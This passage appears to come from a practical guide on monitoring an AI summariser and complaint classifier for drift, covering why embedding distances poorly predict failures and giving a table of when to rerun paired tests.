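The size of the distance was also a poor guide to how badly the model would do on a new source. Functions from the most recent vulnerability reports were the farthest from the training data on average, and the model classified 57.4% of them correctly. Functions from software projects missing from the training data were closer, but its accuracy on them was lower, at 51.7%. The researchers conclude that severe failure requires a large distance, but their results contradict this, because accuracy on one type of memory error, "use after free",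 was only 54.2% at a moderate average distance.

These results concern code, and the study did not test machine-generated text, but the same weakness would probably appear with summaries. "Customer requests a refund for a heater" looks like thousands of ordinary refund summaries, so its distance is small even if the summariser left out the burning smell. Distances are therefore better for choosing extra complaints for people to label than for deciding which labels to trust. Some complaints with large distances will be harmless, for example because a new template changed the layout of every summary.

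### When to retest

The company needs a full paired test when something changes the text the classifier receives or how the classifier makes decisions. If the model and the prompt both change, *AI Assurance* recommends testing each change separately before testing them together, because otherwise nobody can tell which change caused a failure.

A retest costs less than the first test because a new summariser doesn't change the case labels. The company can reuse its labelled complaints and pay only for new summaries and for people to read the ones that led to errors. It should replace some of the complaints each time so that the test set reflects its current products.

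| Event or alarm | Response |
|---|---|
| A new summariser model, or a new prompt that affects length or content | Full paired test before the switch |
| A retrained classifier or a new threshold | Full paired test |
| A new language, product line or group of customers | Label a sample, then run a paired test on those complaints |
| More changed decisions in the fixed set than noise explains, with no announced update | Rerun the set the next day, and run a full test if the result repeats |
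| Average score moves, but the fixed set gives the same results | Probably a change in what customers write about; check the random sample |
| Distances rise after a change of template or layout | Probably a false alarm; label some of the farthest complaints |
| The detector flags fewer complaints | Test the detector on text from newer models before concluding that customers use them less |

If an announced change fails the test, the company can keep using the old version while the provider still offers it. If the provider has already replaced the model, the company can send the classifier the original complaints until the new version passes.
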